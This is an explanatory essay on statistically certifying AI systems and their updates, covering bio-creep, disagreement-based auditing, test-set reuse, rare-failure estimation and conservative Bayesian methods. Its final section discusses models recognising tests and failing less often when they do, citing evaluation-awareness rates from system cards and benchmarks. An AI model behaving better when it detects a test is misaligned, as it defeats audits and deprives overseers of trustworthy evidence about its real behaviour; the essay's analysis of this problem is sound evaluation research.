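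Feng, Emerson and Simon examined the problem for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They treated an approval policy as an automatic rule that tests each proposed modification and decides whether to adopt it. In their simulations, simple policies without an error guarantee regularly led to bio-creep. Two other policies controlled it while still approving most of the useful modifications. One limits the number of bad approvals, and the other limits both their share and the share of bad versions that serve as benchmarks for later ones. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such control holds only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Data from a hospital whose mix of patients changes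 from year to year do not meet this condition.

Bio-creep can happen because an auditor wrongly approves updates that lose more than the tolerance, or because losses within the tolerance add up. An error budget limits only the wrongful approvals. Zhang and colleagues mention several ways to limit the smaller losses, such as comparing every release with the same fixed reference version or setting a total tolerance that all releases share. If the refund agent may never be more than half a point worse than its *first* certified version, six updates together can lose no more than the half point allowed for one. A fixed failure threshold of 5% also stops the decline eventually, but it lets an agent's failure rate rise from 1% to just under 5%.

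Medical regulators have had to decide which updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) originally approved only locked algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they plan and, in an algorithm change protocol, how they will keep the device safe and effective. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses this protocol as the core of the FDA's answer to what ethicists call the update problem. The approach has since become the predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave a legal basis in December 2022. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the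 manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as a major change, which the manufacturer has to submit for review. New training data count as a major change only if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version. Comparing with a registered version helps against bio-creep, because a series of small updates does not change the version used for comparison. But like any rule that reacts only to detected harm, this rule is easy to satisfy with a small test. With 100 test cases for each version, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% would be statistically significant less than a fifth of the time.

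### Labelling only the cases where two versions differ

Comparing two versions can take far fewer labels than testing the new one from scratch. If both versions of the refund agent approve the same request, they are both right or both wrong, and the request does not show which version is better. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a method called DISCERN on this fact. Let Δ be the increase in the error rate from the old version to the new one, and ρ the share of cases on which their outputs differ. Then

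|Δ| ≤ ρ,

because the remaining cases contribute nothing to the difference. If some errors cost more than others, the bound becomes B·ρ, where B is the cost of the worst error.

An auditor can estimate ρ, the share of requests that the two versions decide differently, by running both on live requests. If the upper bound on ρ is below the tolerance ε, the update passes without any labels. For instance, if a new version decides 0.4% of requests differently, its error rate can be at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the old version's.

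The same reasoning can extend a certificate to a new version. Suppose an auditor has shown two things, each at an error level of 2.5%: the old agent's failure rate is below 4.2%, and the two versions differ on fewer than 0.7% of requests. The new agent's failure rate is then below 4.9%, at a total error level of 5%.

If the versions differ too often for this shortcut, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements, weights each one according to its chance of selection, and builds a confidence sequence for Δ. It certifies the update when the upper end falls below ε and raises an alarm when the lower end rises above zero. If the update is worse by half the tolerance, Δ is both above zero and below ε, so either verdict would be correct. DISCERN may use another model's guess about a case to choose which disagreements to label, but the choice must not depend on the outcome. For example, labelling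 requests because customers had complained about them would bias the estimate.

The saving depends on ρ, the share of cases on which the versions differ. Cases on which they agree add nothing to the variance, so the number of cases needed grows roughly as ρ/ε². If the auditor labels only the disagreements, the number of labels grows roughly as ρ²/ε². When the versions differ on 5% of cases, this takes about a twentieth as many labels as labelling every case. Balachandran proves that no valid method can improve on this growth rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

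The main experiments used 715 pairs of text, document and image classifiers for which Balachandran could compute the true change in error rate. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates ended without using any labels. In the 163 audits where the versions differed on more than 1% of cases, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for an auditor who labelled everything. It raised an alarm for 98.6% of updates that reduced accuracy by at least two points, and never for an update that was no worse than the old version. The confidence sequence missed the true difference in one of 4,290 streams.

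Balachandran also tested 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models, with similar results. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies now deploy, and all of them classified text rather than generating it.

DISCERN's guarantees do not cover open-ended text that a person or another model has to judge. Two versions of a chatbot will rarely answer a question in the same words, so ρ would be close to 100% and the method would save almost nothing. A judge may also give different scores to identical answers, which breaks the rule that agreement means equal loss. Balachandran extends the bound to losses that change smoothly with a numerical score, but not to free text. The method could therefore check whether the refund agent approves the right payments, but not whether its letters to customers are clear and polite.

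Balachandran sets the error level for the k-th update in proportion to 1/k², so that the chance of ever issuing a false verdict stays within a fixed limit. This rules out only the bio-creep caused by wrong approvals, although he concludes that it rules out bio-creep in general. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ten updates that each raise the error rate by 0.9 points could all pass correctly, raising it by nine points in total.

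### What a reused test set gives away

An error budget for a series also needs test cases that the developer has not used to shape the new version. Balachandran argues that audits may share traffic without harming the guarantee, since the union bound does not require independent tests. But the bound adds up the error levels of the individual tests, so each level must be valid to begin with, and a test has no known error level if the developer has adjusted the agent to earlier results on the same cases.

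Even a pass or fail result gives a developer information about the test set. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 50%. A developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every answer in the sets that fail, and then takes the most common answer to each question across all 100 sets. These answers will score about 60% on this test, although the developer would still get only about half of any new questions right. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in 2015.

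*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* calculates how much larger a test set must be to withstand such leaks. It describes a system that tests every new version of a model automatically and tells the developer whether it passed. Estimating accuracies to within ε, with a probability δ of error, takes

n = ln(M/δ) / (2ε²)

labels, where M is the number of different models that the developer might submit. With ε = 1 percentage point and δ = 0.01%, a single model takes about 46,000 labels. If the developer submits 32 models without seeing any results, M is 32 and the test needs 63,000. If the developer sees each result before building the next model, 32 passes and fails can occur in 2^32 different orders, and each order could lead to a different model. Setting M to 2^32, about 4.3 billion, raises the number of labels to 156,000.

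The simplest remedy is to collect fresh cases for every version. The system in the paper instead warns its users when a test set has been reused too often to remain reliable, and they can then give the old cases to the developers for training. It can also send the results to a third party so that the developers learn nothing from them. The paper estimates that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 simple cases in a day, and describes this as a reasonable amount of work each month. The system uses the structure of common test conditions to reduce the number of labels needed, in some cases by up to a factor of 100.

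In the paper's third option, which suits certification well, the developer sees each result until a version passes, and the auditor then retires the test set. Every result before the first pass must be a failure, so 32 attempts can produce only 32 different models instead of 4.3 billion. For the refund agent, an auditor could keep a sealed set of cases for up to twenty attempts and run each attempt at an error level of 0.25%. Under the zero-failure rule this takes 117 cases, about twice the 59 needed for a single attempt. The auditor can tell the developer only that the agent failed, not how often or on which requests, so the developer needs other cases to diagnose the failures.

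Two methods allow even more reuse by limiting what each answer reveals. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed allowance. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for leaderboards, shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most 100 times, so most submissions reveal little. Both methods keep the reported scores accurate, but an auditor still has to compare a valid bound with the threshold to certify a system.

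### A guarantee for all future versions

Test cases don't need to be reused when a computer can generate new ones. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, consider AI agents that analyse data to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as the original. They want to limit false positives, in which the agent answers yes when the right answer is no. An auditor can simulate as many studies as necessary in which the right answer is no, and count how often the agent answers yes.

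Each time someone proposes a new version, their procedure freezes it, simulates new studies under a range of conditions, and computes an upper bound on its false positive rate for each condition. The version replaces the current one only if every bound is at or below 4.52%. The error level for the r-th proposal shrinks in proportion to 1/r², and the whole series shares a budget δ of 0.5%. The chance of *ever* deploying a version with a false positive rate above 4.52% in the tested conditions is therefore at most 0.5%, however many versions follow and however the developer chooses them. For a single future study under these conditions, the chance of a false positive is then at most

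4.52% + (1 − 4.52%) × 0.5% = 5%.

Allowing an unlimited series of proposals requires only modestly more testing. Sun and colleagues give a number of simulated studies that is always enough for a good version to pass with high probability. For a version one percentage point below the limit, that number is about 24,000 per condition for the first proposal and 58,000 for the hundredth. The procedure holds every version to the same fixed limit, so small losses cannot add up beyond it.

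Sun and colleagues compared five rules for deploying updates to two agents, one for drug studies and one for online product experiments. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, propose ten updates in a row, and repeated each series 20 times. The table shows how many series included a deployed version with a false positive rate above 5%.

| Rule for deploying an update | Drug studies | Product experiments |
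|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if the agent detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Pass a fixed set of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from a list of settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Test each version on new simulations | 0% | 0% |

The second rule did so badly because raising the false positive rate is an easy way to detect more real effects. In one series of product experiments, the rule let that rate rise to 82%. The list of settings was safe but blocked any new kind of analysis the language model came up with. In the drug studies, the list achieved only 52% of the power that the best valid updates would have given, compared with 82% for testing on new simulations.

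The results provide less evidence about the danger of reusing a test set. In principle the danger is extreme, because an agent could be right on every stored study and wrong on every new one. But in the drug experiment, the harmful updates got through because they raised the false positive rate under conditions that the fixed set did not include. In the product experiment, the fixed set did include the relevant conditions, and the agent reached 98% of the best possible power, slightly more than with new simulations. Also, twenty series without a bad deployment would, on their own, show only that the rate of bad deployments is below 14%, and the much stronger limit of 0.5% comes from the proof.

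The proof covers only the conditions the auditor simulates, and it assumes that the agent cannot tell a simulated study from a real one. Under conditions the auditor had not simulated, the deployed drug-study agents stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 cases and reached 5.8% in the worst case.

Some updates need no new test. If an agent can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, the auditor can test a combined rule that gives a positive result whenever *any* of those analyses would. The agent cannot have a higher false positive rate than this rule, whichever language model makes the choice. The developer can then replace the model or rewrite its instructions without a new test, as long as the set of analyses stays the same. However, the combined rule can have a noticeably higher false positive rate than the individual analyses. In one example with two tests that each have a false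 positive rate near 5%, running the second whenever the first is negative raises the rate to 5.87%.

Most AI systems lack the simulator that makes this approach easy. Nobody can generate unlimited realistic refund requests and know the right decision for each, so testing each new version of the refund agent uses up requests that someone has to collect and label.

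## Certifying very low failure rates

A developer needs at least 59 labelled cases to certify that the refund agent decides fewer than 5% of requests wrongly, and can collect that many again for each new version. Other failures have to be far rarer. A company might tolerate one wrong refund in fifty but not one leaked customer file in a million conversations, and aviation authorities require less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

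### The cost of direct testing

Under the zero-failure rule, certifying a failure rate below t with 95% confidence takes about 3/t clean runs.

| Threshold | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A thousand copies of the agent running at once could complete the three million runs in about two days, but someone would have to supply three million realistic conversations and recognise a leak in any of them.

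Tests of physical systems are harder to speed up. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, which would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

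Projecting the improvement from bugs already fixed may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it to the required level. On that line, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

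In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 12 years to drive that far. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, some deaths will occur during the test, and showing that the cars are safer takes about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries.

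Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, almost the required 275 million. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. But *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Counting this death as a failure raises the bound to 1.75 and the required distance to 435 million miles, so an auditor should fix the definition of failure in advance. Waymo also changed its software over the 271.3 million miles and drove mostly on city streets, while the human figure covers all American roads.

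Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes alone. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking.

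### What a clean record predicts

A company usually wants to know how long a clean record is likely to last, which depends on how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Suppose an assessor starts by considering all rates equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n + m) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

This probability equals one half when m = n + 1, so after 59 clean runs there is an even chance of 60 more, and after three million an even chance of about three million more. If the agent handles a hundred times as many conversations as the test contained, the chance that none of them goes wrong is about 1%.

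Littlewood and Strigini derive the same rule for hours of operation. If an assessor has no other information and wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure, they must first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A developer's good track record doesn't help much. Suppose ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets. If the assessor began by considering all success rates equally likely, the chance that the next product meets its target is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours.

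Other writers took the paper to mean that nobody could ever justify a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never set such a limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the grader matter more in such tests. If the grader misses half of all leaks, three million conversations without a reported leak support an upper bound of two leaks per million conversations instead of one. If it misses every leak of a certain kind, more conversations will not reveal the problem.

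### Using prior knowledge cautiously

An assessor often has good reasons to trust a system before testing it. For example, a short, carefully checked program may block every refund above a set amount. But to state a full prior, the assessor must guess a probability for every range of failure rates, and those guesses can determine the result when a test produces no failures. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result.

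Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through a case in which an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, and has no other opinion. Before any test, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

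0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt. After 50 clean demands, the expert can rule out a system that always fails. The most damaging place for the 1% is now a failure rate of about 2%, which is high enough to matter but low enough for a system to survive 50 demands 36% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives

(0.99 × 0.9995^50 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.98^50 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.9995^50 + 0.01 × 0.98^50) ≈ 0.000573.

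Fifty demands have made the figure 18 times smaller, but more testing can never bring it below 0.0005 unless the expert also states a belief about lower rates. The expert could give a probability, however small, that the failure rate is below some lower figure. The result would then approach that figure as the system handled more demands without failing. But Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such small probabilities. The expert could instead give some probability that the system has no faults. That may be reasonable for a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

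*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe. The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. Under the worst prior, this takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs the odds to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

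The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. Anyone who does not share the assessor's initial confidence therefore has much less reason to trust this result than a certificate with a 5% error level.

An optimistic prior can also make certification harder if failures occur. With 43 deaths, RAND's method needs about 5 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20% below the human one, while the conservative method with 90% initial confidence needs 79 billion. In this case, the worst prior puts the 90% on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, 10^-15 per mile. Since 43 deaths would be almost impossible at that rate, they are strong evidence that the rate is too high.

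Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of a car whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than its predecessor, 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The last figure is more than the first version needed.

The worst prior depends on the question being asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the prior that gives the lowest probability of completing a given number of future demands without failure, for any number of past failures. This prior differs from the worst prior for bounding the failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one can make a system look safer than the evidence justifies. Salako and Muhammad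 also warn that even slight dependence between runs can change the result considerably.

Sometimes it is better to lower the reliability required of the system. In the early 1990s, the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues describe how a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware system as a backup. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence. Supporting such a claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. The refund agent's operator could similarly require a person to approve large payments, as long as that person catches the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

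### Splitting a rare failure into stages

A simulator lets an auditor spend most runs on situations that are already going wrong. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described this technique, now called multilevel splitting, in 1951 for particles passing through thick shields.

Suppose the company fears the refund agent might pay out $1 million in false refunds in a single session. The auditor sets intermediate danger levels at $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. The first stage runs 1,000 sessions from the beginning and saves the complete state of each one that reaches $10, including the conversation, the agent's memory and the accounts. The second stage starts 1,000 sessions from randomly chosen saved states and saves those that reach $100. The auditor continues up to $1 million. By the chain rule, the probability of the disaster is the product of the six stage probabilities. If one in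 ten sessions at each stage reaches the next level, the probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

The relative variance of the estimate for one stage, meaning its variance divided by the square of the true value, is

(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

If the stages are independent, the six variances add up to about 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Splitting achieves this precision with 6,000 runs, most of which cover only part of a session. Achieving it with whole sessions would take over 18 million runs.

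However, the result is an estimate, not an upper bound, and can be badly wrong without warning. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 sessions that reach $10, the agent has misread its spending limit and will carry on to $1 million. The true probability of the disaster is then about one in 10,000. The first stage produces only about 100 saved states, so there is a 90% chance that none contains the misreading. In that case the auditor reports about one in a million, a hundred times too low, with an apparent error of 23%. The average over many repetitions would be right, because the occasional sample that includes the misreading gives a figure about ten times too high, but a company will probably run the procedure only once.

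The auditor could compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound for each stage, dividing a 5% error level equally among the six stages. In this example the product of the bounds would be about four in a million. But the bounds require independent starting states, and after the first stage the 1,000 restarted sessions come from only about 100 histories. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing the starting states themselves, but they must then show that the states resemble those the agent would reach on its own.

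Splitting also requires the auditor to know which situations lead towards the disaster. If the agent can pay $1 million in a single step, the intermediate levels do not help. Splitting also needs randomness in the agent's answers or the simulated customers, because otherwise every session restarted from the same state would end the same way.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A chatbot that answers single questions may have no intermediate stages, but some questions are still more likely than others to produce a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these differences. It defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model could refuse a question a hundred times in a row and still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering it. Evaluators can sometimes calculate such small chances from the probabilities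 the model assigns to the words of a particular answer.

The largest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise with the number of questions. Suppose it is one in a million among 10 questions, one in 100,000 among 100, and one in 10,000 among 1,000. These points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the line continues to 100,000 questions, the worst of them will produce the dangerous answer 1% of the time. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, explains why many different distributions follow this kind of regular pattern.

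The paper argues that forecasting for billions of questions, too many to test before release, takes only slightly more extrapolation. But the further the forecast extends, the more it depends on the shape of the curve. The straight line in this example would reach 100% at ten million questions, so the actual curve has to bend before then, and the first thousand questions may not be enough to tell where.

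The paper suggests several improvements, including checking how well the extreme-value distribution fits for each forecast, modelling whether the test questions capture the extremes, and adding uncertainty estimates. Without uncertainty estimates, a forecast cannot support a certificate with a known error level. The forecast also assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. The paper expresses hope that this is true for many kinds of risk, but it is false if attackers deliberately search for questions that get past the model's safeguards. Evaluators can search for such questions too, and the paper suggests combining this search with forecasting. After release, an operator could keep updating the forecast with real questions, which would reveal some of the ways they differ from past ones.

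### A proposal to certify one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl want to certify failure rates as low as one in a billion with a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy developed with Guy Katz. It estimates how often small random disturbances would make a neural network give a wrong answer. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the auditor would

1. take an image that the network classifies correctly and create many random variations of it, all within a set size of disturbance;
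2. record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each variation;
3. check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, and if they don't, rescale them with a power function (a Box–Cox transformation) and check again;
4. use the fitted normal distribution to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen cut-off.

Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.40. The cut-off is six standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. The highest of 1,000 scores would typically be only about 0.26. The one-in-a-billion estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution in a region where the auditor has no data.

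A related tool, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly chosen images of the same category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

Levy and Perl report two comparisons of RoMA with exact calculations. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA took less than 16 minutes to estimate probabilities within 1% of the exact ones, while the exact method took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test even after rescaling, but RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

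These are good results for measuring a robustness of about 94%, but they don't show that the method works for failure rates of one in a billion. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than such a rate. Even if the scores are exactly normally distributed, a small error in the fit can greatly change the estimated failure probability. If the true standard deviation in the pedestrian example is 0.0525 instead of 0.05, the failure probability is more than five times as high.

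The normality check gives only limited protection. Passing the Anderson–Darling test means the auditor found no clear departure from a normal distribution. Small samples pass more easily, and a pass is little evidence about the far tail. If the test fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. But their framework requires an authority to fix that range publicly before testing. Changing it in response to the results changes the claim being certified, so the auditor needs fresh data.

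gRoMA also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary images, those misses do not enter the calculation, although they matter most to the pedestrians.

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They describe how a developer would run gRoMA and what would follow from a pass or a failure, but they report no test of an actual braking system and call full empirical validation a priority for future work. The limit is also per hour, while RoMA's probabilities are per disturbed image, and the example does not convert between the two. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any single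 missed image could cause a crash, the limit per image would be about 3 in 10^14.

Even without this conversion, the proposed calculation is not feasible. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but do not give the number. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the inequality requires

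n ≥ ln(1/α)/(2t²) = ln(100)/(2 × 10^-18) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

samples. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule needs only about 4.6 billion clean samples, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more because it also has to cover systems that fail half the time, whose results vary far more. But 4.6 billion is still an enormous number of independent, correctly labelled images of pedestrians, and a single miss would prevent certification.

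Levy and Perl take the limit of one in a billion from aviation and present it as proof that very strict numerical limits are practical. But aviation authorities don't test software for a billion hours either. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the industry's software guidelines require a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification".

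## When test results do not carry over to use

Every guarantee described so far assumes that a test case is as likely to fail as a case in actual use. This assumption is false if the company misdescribes how people use the system, if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if conditions change after the audit. Scoring mistakes can also make the recorded failure rate differ from the real one. Running more tests does not reduce any of these errors.

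Much of the evidence on their size comes from deVadoss's further synthetic simulations of the 400-run audit, which has a 5% threshold and allows at most 11 failures.

### Misdeclared use

An auditor often has to rely on the company's own description of its traffic. The refund agent that gets half of disputes wrong, and 5.9% of requests overall, has a 0.25% chance of passing the 400-run audit. If the company declares that only 5% of requests are disputes instead of 10%, and the auditor draws test cases in that proportion, the chance rises to 27%. If the company declares no disputes, the audit covers only routine requests and the agent almost always passes.

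deVadoss proposes a penalty based on the traffic that a regulator later observes. Each request that arrives gets a score of

S = Σⱼ (qⱼ − xⱼ)²,

where qⱼ is the declared share of type j, and xⱼ is 1 for the type that arrived and 0 for all others. The company pays the average score multiplied by a weight λ. The table shows the scores when 10% of requests are really disputes.

| Declared share of disputes | Score of a routine request | Score of a dispute | Average score |
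|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.180 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.185 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0.200 |

The true declaration has the lowest average score. Any other declaration adds the sum of the squared differences between the declared and the actual shares. Halving a small lie therefore cuts the added score to a quarter but cuts the benefit only roughly in half. For this reason, deVadoss finds that some small lie generally remains profitable however large the penalty, although the penalty does limit how much a company can gain by lying.

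The simulation covered 500 companies with eight types of request each and failure rates between 1% and 12%. A certificate was worth 1 to the company, which could shift its declaration towards the types that met the 5% limit. In 421 cases, the true failure rate was above the limit.

| Penalty weight λ | Companies that declare truthfully | Chance that an unfit system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
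| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

At a weight of 10, unfit systems pass about as rarely as they would if every company were honest. But the weight needed depends on how much failure rates differ between types. The refund company would still lie at this weight, because declaring no disputes adds only 0.2 to its penalty and makes it almost certain to get a certificate worth 1. In the simulation, the median weight needed to make honesty the best choice was 1.33, but the highest was 939. The regulator also needs to see the real traffic, and deVadoss expects that cloud providers and app stores will be able to supply it.

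### Systems that recognise a test

Suppose the auditor has the right mix of requests, but the agent recognises a test case with probability d and then fails less often by a fraction ε. If its failure rate in use is p, a test case fails with probability

d · p(1 − ε) + (1 − d) · p = p(1 − dε).

The chance of false certification is then the probability of at most 11 failures in 400 runs at this lower rate. deVadoss calculates this probability for ε = 60%.

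| Share of tests recognised | Passes if the true rate is 6% | Passes if it is 8% | Passes if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 37.1% | 12.2% |

If an agent with a true failure rate of 6% recognises every test, it fails only 2.4% of test cases. A longer audit would make this problem worse, because it would give stronger evidence that the failure rate on tests is below 5%.

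An auditor who knew that dε was at most 0.6 could compensate by requiring a failure rate below 2% in testing, which takes 149 runs without a failure instead of 59. However, auditors rarely know d or ε, and no correction works for an agent that recognises every test and never fails one.

### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about the origin of each transcript. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three developers scored higher than its predecessors.

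Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model may detect less when it isn't asked. Treating them this way assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the questions, and using one fixed set for all models lowered the scores by up to 0.08.

An agent may also mistake real use for a test. When Li and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions, about half of the answers called the session a test. If an agent takes more care whenever it suspects a test, these false alarms make it more careful in some real use too, which narrows the gap between its failure rates in tests and in use. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 83% of test cases and 50% of real ones, and fails 60% less often when it does. If its failure rate in use is 6%, it fails 4.3% of test cases and has a 7% chance of passing the audit. With the same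 failure rate in use but no false alarms, the chance would be 46%.

Developers also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes a simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, in which another language model imitated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In scenarios that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, built to look for deception and sabotage, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

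An agent with a 6% failure rate that failed 60% less often in tests it recognised would have a 0.5% chance of passing the audit if it recognised 9.6% of the tests, and a 9% chance if it recognised 50.6%. Replaying real tasks may therefore distort an audit much less than using invented scenarios. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

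Evaluators who read a model's written reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness that the model does not express. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, "not always verbalized". For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, signals inside the model suggested it was considering whether it was being tested.

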